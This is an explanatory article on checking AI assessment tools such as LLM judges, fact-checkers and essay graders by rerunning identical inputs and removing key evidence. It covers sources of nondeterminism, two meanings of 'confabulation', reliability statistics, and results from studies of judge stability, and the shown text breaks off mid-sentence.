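# Testing AI assessment tools with repeated inputs and removed evidence

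## What do the two checks test, and what counts as a hallucination?

An AI assessment tool is software that reads material and returns a verdict: a label, a score, or a choice between two items. Most also return a rationale, meaning the reasons and citations given with the verdict. An essay grader takes a student's essay and a marking scheme and returns a score from 1 to 6 with a paragraph of comments. A fact-checker takes a claim and some documents and returns a label such as "true" or "false". An image reader takes a chest X-ray and returns a list of findings. Some of the text tools are LLM judges, which means that a developer writes grading instructions for a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and the model writes the verdict.

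AI assessment tools sometimes hallucinate, a broad term for stating things that are false or that the supplied material does not support. For example, an AI grader may praise a quotation that the essay doesn't contain, and the praise will read as smoothly as an accurate comment. Experts could look for hallucinations by checking every verdict by hand, but that would take about as much work as doing without the tool. Two checks that take less work are to give the tool the same input several times and to give it the input with the key evidence removed.

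### A fact-checker with twelve passages

For example, a fact-checking tool built on an LLM might read a claim and twelve numbered passages, answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and cite a passage. Here the claim is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Passage 7 gives the opening date, 19 March 1932. The other eleven cover the bridge's design, tolls and repainting, and nobody could work out the opening year from them. The correct output is "supported", citing passage 7.

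In the repeated-input test, the tester submits this claim and these twelve passages several times under identical settings and compares the verdicts. If they differ, something other than the material caused the difference.

In the evidence-removal test, the tester deletes passage 7, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the tool again. The correct verdict is now "not enough information", so the tester checks whether the tool changes its verdict to that.

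"Not enough information" is an abstention, a statement that the passages do not allow a verdict. It does not dispute the claim itself, since the bridge opened in 1932 whether or not passage 7 is included. The second check is complicated by parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can use without reading it in the input. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The bridge's opening date very likely appeared many times in an LLM's training text, so the LLM can produce it with no passages at all. With passage 7 removed, the tool might still return the true verdict "supported" but make up a citation to passage 3 because its output format requires one.

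A common explanation for why tools answer when they could abstain is that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention, so models keep answering even when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats this explanation. Some tools also have no way to abstain. A grader that must output a number from 1 to 6 will output one even for an essay with half its pages missing.

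### Why identical inputs give different outputs

An LLM writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next step.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

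*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Suppose the fact-checker scores its possible labels 2 for "supported", 1 for "not enough information" and 0 for "refuted". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so roughly one run in three gives a label other than "supported". At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Engineers use "temperature 0" to mean that the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

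A pseudo-random number generator supplies the randomness in sampling, and its starting number, the seed, fixes the whole sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled run is fully reproducible if the seed, the model, the input, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all stay fixed. In practice, greedy decoding often gives different outputs on repeated runs, even though it makes no random draws and so should, by this reasoning, give the same output every time.

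The underlying reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0, because the 0.1 vanished in the first addition. Do the subtraction first and it returns 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, follows this effect through to the user:

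1. A hosted service gathers requests that arrive at about the same moment and runs them through the model together, as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The batch size affects how the low-level routines on the chip (kernels) split up long sums, and so the order in which they add the numbers.
3. A different order rounds differently, and the scores for the next token shift slightly.
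4. Usually the same token still comes out on top. If two tokens are nearly tied, they can swap places, and greedy decoding then picks the other one.
5. The model builds everything after that on the new token, so the two texts part ways.

In He's demonstration, a model repeatedly answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0. The answers were identical up to the words that introduce his birthplace, after which most continued with "Queens, New York" and a few with "New York City". Other users' traffic only changes the arithmetic here, and no content leaks from one user's request to another's.

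There is some disagreement about the mechanism. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from rounding, but attributes the changing order of addition to parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for the computation an LLM performs when it generates text, because a chip running many threads can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and return the same bits each time. When Horace He swapped in kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, the outputs no longer differed. That is fairly direct evidence that batch size caused the differences in his setup, but it doesn't cover every cause. Yuan and colleagues also list the type and number of chips, which a provider may change without telling anyone.

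Such a small disturbance is more likely to change a verdict when the call was close. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is negligible for tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A tool that gives its label a probability of 99% should therefore return that label whatever the server is doing. But many tools write out their reasoning before the label, and a long rationale contains many places where two words would do about equally well. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, the two were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, "have" came out ahead, and the texts diverged from there. Neither word states a verdict, but the reasoning that follows might affect it, so a tool that reasons at length has more chances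 to reach a different verdict than a tool that outputs one word.

Engineers can remove most of this. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing the arithmetic in a 32-bit number format instead of the usual 16-bit one, which makes the rounding errors much smaller. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that such programs have begun to adopt kernels of the kind He wrote. These kernels run somewhat slower. Someone who rents an assessment tool over the internet usually can't control any of this, and Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed generally won't help there either.

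They also give a more ordinary cause, that the second input may differ from the first. A fact-checker that searches the web for its own passages may retrieve a different set of twelve the second time. The request looks identical to the user, but the model has read different passages. The bridge example avoids this because the tester supplies the passages.

If a verdict changes after the tester deletes passage 7, it may have changed only because the tool ran again, so the tester needs to know how often verdicts change when nothing is deleted. Temperature 0 can also make a tool's verdicts look more certain than they are. With the invented scores above, greedy decoding returns "supported" on every run, even though a third of the probability lies on other labels.

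### Two meanings of "confabulation"

People who write about AI errors often prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". Unfortunately they mean at least two things by it.

The broad meaning of "hallucination" comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST uses "confabulation" for erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial equivalent. The term includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system stated earlier in the same context. NIST also warns of made-up logic and citations that purport to justify an answer.

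The narrow meaning comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change the answer. In their example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. A user who asked only once and got the right answer could not tell that it was partly luck.

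Farquhar and colleagues leave out errors that come from somewhere else, even where the output looks similar:

- errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions
- false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalization

They think that lumping these together with arbitrary errors is unhelpful, since the mechanisms differ and the remedies probably do too. A post by OATML (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford research group behind the paper, gives the practical version. The key test for a confabulation is to ask the same question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. (The paper's own method, semantic entropy, scores how widely the meanings of the sampled answers spread.)

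The two definitions classify the fact-checker's possible errors differently. In the first three rows below, the fact-checker has all twelve passages, but in the last row the tester has deleted passage 7.

| What the tool returns | Broad sense? | Narrow sense? | Do the repeated runs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" in some runs, "refuted" in others | Yes, the "refuted" runs | Yes, the "refuted" runs | Yes |
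| "Refuted" in every run | Yes | No | No |
| "Supported" in every run, always citing passage 3 | Yes, the citation | No | No |
| "Supported" in every run, with passage 7 gone | Arguably, since it goes beyond the input | No | No |

Repetition can expose the error in the first row. No number of runs will expose the errors in the other rows, because nothing in them varies. The second row is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives with the same meaning every time. When the paper came out, the University of Oxford (2024) quoted Sebastian Farquhar on this limit: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

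The last row raises a different problem because its verdict is true. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses a common distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied input. A verdict of "supported" with passage 7 removed is factual but unfaithful. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know when the bridge opened, but it should matter a good deal to someone who bought the tool to find out what a set of documents establishes. The evidence-removal test checks for this sort of error.

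There is a case for the broad definition because NIST is writing about risk, and a doctor who acts on a false summary of a patient's records is misled whether or not the model would repeat the falsehood. But the kind of error affects the kind of harm. Ganesh and colleagues associate random errors with confusion, loss of trust and cherry-picking among answers, and persistent errors with the spread of misinformation. They describe two models that made the same mistake on a question about treating a pregnant woman. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one model switched between answers, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Asking again could therefore reveal the first model's error. Shuffling changes the input slightly, so this isn't strictly a repeated-input test, but it shows the same contrast between random and persistent errors.

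The narrow definition is more useful for testing because it picks out the errors that repetition can find. The simplest convention is to use "hallucination" for the broad sense and "confabulation" for the narrow one. Otherwise a vendor could run the same inputs ten times and truthfully report finding no confabulations in the *Nature* sense, and a customer who knows NIST's broader use of the word could conclude that the tool doesn't make things up.

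### Reliability and validity

The two definitions draw on an older distinction in measurement theory between reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure.

A bathroom scale can be reliable without being accurate. If someone steps on it three times in a minute and it reads 68, 74 and 71 kilograms, it is unreliable, and no single reading is much use, though the average might be. If it reads 74 every time and the person weighs 71, it is reliable but wrong. The repeated-input test is like stepping on the scale several times. Reliability still matters. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) observe that patients and physicians would be very suspicious of an AI radiologist that gave contradictory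 readings of the same X-ray. They label a model "SURE" of a question when nearly all of ten repetitions agree, but note that this does not mean the model is correct.

The evidence-removal test checks whether a tool's output depends on the evidence, which is one part of validity. It is like stepping off the scale to see whether it returns to zero. If it still shows 74, the number never depended on the person, and the earlier matching readings were worthless as measurements of the person's weight. A scale that overstates every weight by 5% would pass both checks, because it gives the same reading each time and returns to zero when empty. A fact-checker can likewise pass both and still be wrong if it misreads passage 7 the same way on every run and abstains when the passage is missing.

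## How is a repeated-input test run?

Some features of AI services can spoil a repeated-input test. For example, some services store recent answers and return the stored copy when they receive the same request again, so the model doesn't run a second time.

### The procedure

For the fact-checker with its claim about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and its twelve passages, the steps are:

1. Save the exact input, including the instructions, the claim, the passages and their order. If the tool normally searches for its own passages, save the results of one search and supply those every time.
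2. Fix the model version and record which version answered each request. A name ending in "latest" is only a pointer, and the provider can move it to a newer model overnight.
3. Use the settings that the tool has in real work. A tester who wants to know how much of the variation comes from sampling can add a second batch at temperature 0.
4. Start a fresh session for every run. In a continuing chat the model reads its earlier verdict along with the passages, so the second input differs from the first.
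5. Turn off response caching, the storing of answers described above.
6. Run every item once, then go through the whole set again, and so on. This spreads each item's runs over different moments and so over different server loads, which can affect the output even at temperature 0.
7. Compare the verdicts, then the rationales.

Researchers don't always do all of this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares tools that mark answers against a list of criteria, requested one of its judges under a "latest" name and did not log the version in its main runs. A separate stability study on the same day logged the version, which was the same for all 2,250 requests.

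Caching, in which a service answers a repeated request with a stored response, is easier to miss. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran LLM judges ten times on each item at temperature 0 without trying to prevent caching. The verdicts varied a little, so the platform can't have answered every repeat from storage, but it may have answered some. A stored answer always matches the original, so caching can only make a tool look more stable, and Ayyagari therefore treats the measured rates of instability as minimums. If a service doesn't allow caching to be turned off, the tester can add a nonce, a meaningless string that differs each time, so that no two requests match. The inputs are then not quite identical, so turning caching off is better where possible.

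Each output also has to contain a readable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one judge's outputs had no usable verdict, apparently because the model kept repeating itself and hit the length limit before reaching the verdict at the end. Ayyagari fixed this by requiring a structured output with one field for the explanation and another that accepts only the permitted labels. Any remaining failures should count as a separate outcome, because a missing verdict is also a problem for the user.

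### Which items to include

Tools rarely change their verdicts on easy items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a stability study of a judge that gave the probability that an answer met a criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the judge's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A tool that gives inconsistent verdicts on every borderline case could therefore get a perfect result if the test set has no such cases.

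A test set made up only of close calls overstates how often verdicts change in ordinary use. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had LLM judges choose between answers of nearly equal quality, and calls this a stress test because the judges might be steadier when one answer is plainly better. A sensible test uses a random sample of real work, which shows how often users will meet a changed verdict, and a separate set of borderline items with its own results. The borderline set could include essays near the pass mark and items on which human graders disagreed. To make a borderline item for the fact-checker, the tester could replace passage 7 with one that says only that builders finished the bridge early in 1932, which makes an opening that year likely without stating it.

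### Comparing the rationales

Citations are the simplest part of a rationale to compare. If all ten runs return "supported" but seven cite passage 7 and three cite passage 3, the verdict is stable even though the cited evidence varies.

Free text takes more work. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, studied LLM judges that checked whether AI-written HR documents followed their instructions. Software pulled the core of each rationale out of the text (a number, a quotation or the main assertion) and grouped the ones that meant the same. The reasoning stability of an item is then

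*R* = (runs in the largest group) / (all runs)

The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But when they decided whether a document kept to 200 words, the largest group of runs with matching justifications made up only about 19% of the runs on average. The judges would return "yes" each time but justify it with different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another, at most one of which could be right.

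Low reasoning stability isn't always a bad sign, though. When the judges decided whether a career statement was action-oriented, *R* was about 35% because they picked different verbs as evidence. If "transform" and "lead" are both in the text, both rationales are fine. A tester therefore has to read some of the differing rationales to see whether they conflict.

### Reworded prompts and changed order

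Rerunning a tool on an identical input under the same conditions tests its repeatability. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye measurements, follows the usual convention in measurement science, in which repeatability is the agreement between measurements when every condition stays the same, and reproducibility is the agreement when conditions change. Testers sometimes reword the instructions between runs, or swap the order of two answers the tool is comparing, and report the result as a repeat test. Such changes instead test invariance, meaning whether the tool keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

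A tool can be consistent when the same prompt is repeated but inconsistent when the prompt is reworded. For example, it might return "supported" on every run under one wording and "refuted" on every run under another. Yagubyan tried two prompts that meant the same thing and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Combining a repeated-input test with an answer-order test makes the result hard to interpret. Yagubyan's main experiment changed the order of the two answers at random between runs, so the reported flip rates combine chance with any effect of order. Ayyagari kept the order fixed and tested the reversed order separately. One judge's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model's answers won overall in both orders. In that comparison, at least, order did not make the verdicts vary.

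### Measures for labels

Suppose that ten runs of the fact-checker give "supported" eight times, "refuted" once and "not enough information" once.

The flip rate is the share of runs that do not give the item's most common verdict. With *N* runs, of which *n*_max give the most common verdict,

flip rate = 1 − *n*_max / *N*

In this example, the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. This measure is useful to someone who will run the tool once per item and wants to know how often to expect a different verdict. For a whole test set, the tester averages it over the items.

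Ayyagari instead uses "flip rate" to mean the share of pairs of runs that differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and in this example 17 of them differ, so the same results give a flip rate of 38%. Because the two definitions give different figures, a flip rate should be published with its formula. The expected value of the pairwise version doesn't depend on the number of runs, which is an advantage, because the ordinary version comes out too low when there are few runs. For example, a tool that chooses between two labels by coin toss has a true flip rate of 50%, but in three runs the less common label can appear at most once, and the measured rate averages 25%.

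An average flip rate also doesn't show which items the flips occur on. Ayyagari therefore reports the share of items that ever varied and, separately, the average pairwise rate on those items. In a pilot with 50 items, 20% varied, with an average rate of 32%, for an overall rate of 6.4%. The share of items that ever vary grows as runs are added, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

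Outcome entropy measures how widely the verdicts spread. If *p_i* is the share of runs that give label *i*,

*H* = −Σ_i *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when all runs give the same label and about 1.58 when three labels are equally common. It is useful when there are more than two labels, because the flip rate ignores how the minority runs are divided among the other labels. For example, eight "supported" and two "refuted" runs give an entropy of 0.72, while an eight-one-one split across three labels gives 0.92. The flip rate is 20% in both cases.

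Exact agreement is the share of items on which every run gives the same verdict:

exact agreement = (items with identical verdicts in all runs) / (all items)

The share of items that get the same verdict in every run is the easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist, but it falls as the number of runs increases. An item that gets its usual verdict 90% of the time will be unanimous in about 73% of three-run tests and 35% of ten-run tests.

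### When high agreement means little

Suppose that two fact-checkers each read the same 20 claims twice. The counts are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| "Supported" in both runs | 18 claims | 9 claims |
| "Refuted" in both runs | 0 claims | 9 claims |
| One of each | 2 claims | 2 claims |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |

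Tool A returned "supported" in 38 of its 40 runs. If it had assigned labels at random in those proportions, two runs would still have matched 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Its 90% agreement is therefore no evidence that it distinguishes between claims. Tool B used both labels equally often, so chance would produce only 50% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, set it out,

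α = 1 − *D_o* / *D_e*

where *D_o* is the observed disagreement between runs and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. For tool A this is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05, and for tool B it is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. (Software usually adds a small-sample correction, which gives −0.03 and 0.81.) An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

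Alpha works for scores as well as labels because the tester chooses how to measure the distance between two results. For labels with no order, any mismatch counts as 1. For ranked categories, the distance grows with the number of ratings that lie between the two categories. For true numerical scales, the distance is the squared difference between the two values.

Shergadwala is wary of this sort of correction. On one question, 99.8% of the judges' verdicts agreed, yet Fleiss' kappa, which is related to alpha, was only 0.523. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.996. Shergadwala calls the low kappa an artifact of lopsided labels and recommends AC1. If every verdict is the same, kappa and alpha are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

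Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. The flip rate is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a rerun will change a verdict, and tool A's rate is low. Judging whether the tool reliably tells supported claims from refuted ones requires alpha, and tool A's results can't show that it does. A better test set would include more claims that are in fact refuted. If tool A still returned "supported" for nearly all of them, that would be a bigger problem than its flip rate.

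### Measures for scores

For numerical scores, the basic measure is the standard deviation of the runs on one item. With scores *x_r* and mean *x̄*,

*s* = √( Σ_r (*x_r* − *x̄*)² / (*N* − 1) )

An essay that gets 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 in five runs has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation (*s*) of about 0.7. To combine items, the tester averages their squared *s* values and takes the square root, which gives a result in the same units as the scores. Two runs on the same item will differ by less than 2.77*s* in about 95% of cases (2.77 is 1.96 × √2, assuming roughly bell-shaped errors). Yagubyan measured an *s* of about 0.60 on a 10-point scale. By this rule, two runs on the same answer could differ by 1.7 points, so a tester shouldn't read much into a one-point gap between two answers that the judge scored once each.

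The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares this noise with the real differences between items:

ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance within items)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the right measure if the scores are meant to rank things. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* repeats a widely used guideline, in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

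These bands can mislead, because the ICC depends heavily on how much the items vary. A grader with an *s* of 0.6 has an ICC of 4/(4 + 0.36), or 0.92 ("excellent"), on a mixed set of essays whose underlying scores have a standard deviation of 2. On essays from one strong class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same grader is equally noisy but has an ICC of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.36), or 0.41 ("poor"). A report that gives an ICC should therefore always include the standard deviation *s* and the spread of the items.

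There are also several versions of the ICC. The formulas in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) cover two of them. That paper compares different judges, but repeated runs can take the judges' place:

ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*k* − 1)MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*k* − 1)MSE + *k*(MSC − MSE)/*n*)

Here *k* is the number of runs and *n* the number of items. The mean squares come from an analysis of variance, a standard way to split the variation in a table of scores into parts. MSR reflects differences between items, MSC differences between runs, and MSE the remaining variation. The "C" version measures consistency, so it doesn't change if one run scores every item lower by the same amount. That would reduce the "A" version, which measures absolute agreement.

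Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the different versions of the coefficient and comparing them, since a consistency value above the agreement value reveals systematic error. In a rerun test the two values should be nearly equal, because the runs are interchangeable. If every score in one run is half a point lower than in the others, the most likely explanation is that something changed between runs, such as the model version.

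### How many repeats?

Suppose that 80% of possible runs on an item would give "supported" and the other 20% "refuted". Three runs agree if all are "supported" or all are "refuted", which has a probability of 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%. So a three-run test would miss the inconsistency on this item about half the time. Adding up the binomial probabilities in the same way gives the middle columns below.

| Runs | Chance that all agree | Chance that a majority gives the usual verdict | Highest plausible dissent rate if all agree |
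|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 97% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The last column applies when every run gives the same verdict, and it does not use the 80% assumption. If the true rate of dissenting verdicts is *d*, the probability that *n* runs contain none is (1 − *d*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Ten matching runs are compatible with a dissent rate as high as 26%, and thirty with a rate as high as 9.5%. For ten or more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. A bound below 5% requires 59 matching runs, and one below 1% requires 299.

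The number of repeats needed depends on the test's purpose. Finding an item's usual verdict takes few runs unless the item is borderline, and Yagubyan found that eleven votes were enough for 95% reliability on average. Showing that an item's verdict almost never varies takes far more runs. The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if the tool returned cached results.

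These limits apply to a single item. To estimate a tool's average, a tester can spread the runs over many items, and three runs on each of 500 items will usually give a better estimate than thirty runs on each of 50. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs, found no significant effect on alpha, and settled on three. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge for published rankings. But if a student appeals a grade, the results for other essays won't help much, so the tester has to rerun the student's essay many times.

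More repeats do little to show whether the usual verdict is correct, because runs on the same item tend to share the same errors. If the correlation between ratings of an item is ρ, then *N* ratings carry as much information about the tool's error rate as

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, which makes ten ratings worth between one and two. However large *N* gets, *N*_eff never exceeds 1/ρ.

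### Reliability figures from a single pass

A developer can compute some reliability coefficients from verdicts already on file, without running anything twice. These coefficients come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against reading them as facts about the judge.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might or might not contain. Zhu had put the points in, so the correct verdicts were known. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked each point as present or absent, and its verdicts were readable for 180 of the answers. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points. For example, it marked an expansion valve as present in an answer about refrigerators that never mentioned one.

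The main coefficient in the study is the Kuder–Richardson formula, KR-20. For *K* checklist points,

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ_j *p_j*(1 − *p_j*) / *s_X*²)

where *p_j* is the share of answers credited with point *j* and *s_X*² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others too, in other words when the set has clearly strong and clearly weak answers. On the judge's verdicts it was 0.5223. On the correct verdicts, which contain no errors at all, it was 0.5231. Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given a perfect judge the same mediocre mark.

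The near-match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within answers, which pushed it back up. Zhu's simulations give stronger evidence that KR-20 depends on more than the error rate. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) and a judge with twice that error rate on a more varied set of answers (0.457).

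Because one judge read every answer once, under one prompt, no formula can separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers and between checklist points. Separating them would require varying something about the judging or having the correct verdicts for comparison. Error-free verdicts also scored well below the maximum on two other coefficients that Zhu examined, at 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy.

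These results come from one judge and artificial answers, but the argument about what a single pass can separate doesn't depend on either. Rerunning the judge varies only some of the factors that matter. In an earlier pilot of 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on two passes, and Zhu notes that the resulting coefficient would be 1.000 however good or bad the judge was. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts for comparison, and reporting the judge's error rates directly. Here the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark based on its scores would let through too many answers.

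## How stable are AI assessments when nothing has changed?

When researchers rerun AI assessment tools on identical inputs, most items usually get the same verdict nearly every time, but a minority get verdicts that vary a lot. The size of that minority depends on the task, the criterion and the form of the answer. It may also depend on the model's age, but this is hard to judge because much of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

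### Choosing between two similar answers

LLM judges often have to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Yagubyan gave this task to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (released in 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025). The 29 pairs of answers covered ten kinds of task, including coding, writing and general knowledge. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could choose either answer or call a tie.

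The mean flip rate was 13.6%, so roughly one run in seven gave something other than the judge's usual verdict. But few pairs were close to that average. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 runs, eight pairs never flipped with GPT-4o-mini, and ten never flipped with GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge also had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. A rate above 50% was possible because there were three possible verdicts, and the most common one on that question came up in only 44% of runs. In Ayyagari's 50-item pilot, the variation was similarly concentrated, with all of it on a fifth of the items.

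The type of question seems to matter more than the choice between the two judges. In Yagubyan's data, question category accounts for about 31% of the variance in flip rates between items, and the choice of judge for almost none. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on general knowledge and role-play. On coding questions, the rates were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. On reasoning they were 11% and 32%, and on ethics 0% and 27%. Each category had only two to four questions, so these figures are weak evidence at best, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge.

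Yagubyan also divides the pairs into 14 easy ones, with a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and 15 hard ones, with a mean of 23.6%. "Easy" means a flip rate below 10%, so the gap between the groups follows partly from the definition. The split is more useful for showing how many runs a majority vote needs. On the easy pairs, a majority of three runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. On the hard pairs, it took 15 runs to match it 90% of the time, and even 50 runs fell short of 95%. The overall figure of eleven votes averages over these two groups.

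For a leaderboard built on 100 such comparisons, Yagubyan expects about 14 "incorrect" outcomes in a single pass. The figure counts departures from the judge's usual verdict, which may also be wrong. "Incorrect" is therefore too strong a word, since the study had no human verdicts on these pairs to compare with.

The 13.6% figure may also be too high as an estimate of pure rerun noise in ordinary work. The pairs were deliberately close, with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o, and the judges' scores for both averaged above 9 out of 10. The answer order was also shuffled, so a judge that always chose the first answer shown would appear to change its verdict in about half of the runs, even with no randomness. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose answer "A", which won the majority in 21 of the 29 pairs. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that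 GPT-4o-mini wrote, so this could be a preference for the first position or for the judge's own writing.

Haldar and Hockenmaier reran identical prompts, so shuffled order shouldn't have contributed to their results. One of their tests used MT-Bench, a collection of two-turn conversations in which two chatbots answer the same user. The judge says which chatbot did better or declares a tie. They tried three openly available models from 2024 and 2025, running each one three times:

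- Llama 3.1 (the version with 70 billion parameters) had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.265.
- DeepSeek-R1, in a smaller version distilled into a Qwen model, had an alpha of 0.507.
- Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) had an alpha of 0.563.

All three are well below the usual threshold of 0.8. Qwen 3, the steadiest, gave the same judgment in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations, which is rather low for so few runs. It implies a long-run flip rate of at least 15% on average, close to Yagubyan's result from different models and questions.

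Agreement among human raters on MT-Bench was also low, with an alpha of 0.478, a little below Qwen 3's alpha with itself. The two figures measure different things, because two people can disagree about what makes a good answer while each stays consistent. It would be fairer to compare Qwen 3 with how often a human rater repeats their own verdict, but Haldar and Hockenmaier note that the benchmarks contain no data on this.

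### Criteria and answer formats

The same three judges were steadier on SummaC, a collection in which the judge reads an article and a summary and says whether the summary is factually consistent with the article. Alpha was 0.326 for Llama 3.1, 0.628 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 for Qwen 3, all higher than on MT-Bench. A plausible reason is that a judge can settle most of these questions by checking the article, whereas choosing between two decent chatbot answers is partly a matter of taste.

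Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen 3's ratings for coherence and factual consistency were stable when repeated. All three judges' ratings were unstable for fluency, which covers grammar and style.

It isn't clear why. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that criteria like these may not be well defined, so both people and models waver in their ratings. That would explain the contrast between consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and fluency, where nothing in the article separates a 4 from a 5. But agreement among the human experts who rated the same summaries doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It was highest on consistency (alpha 0.798), lower on fluency (0.588) and lowest on relevance (0.398). If vagueness were the whole explanation, the judges' ratings should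 have been least stable on relevance.

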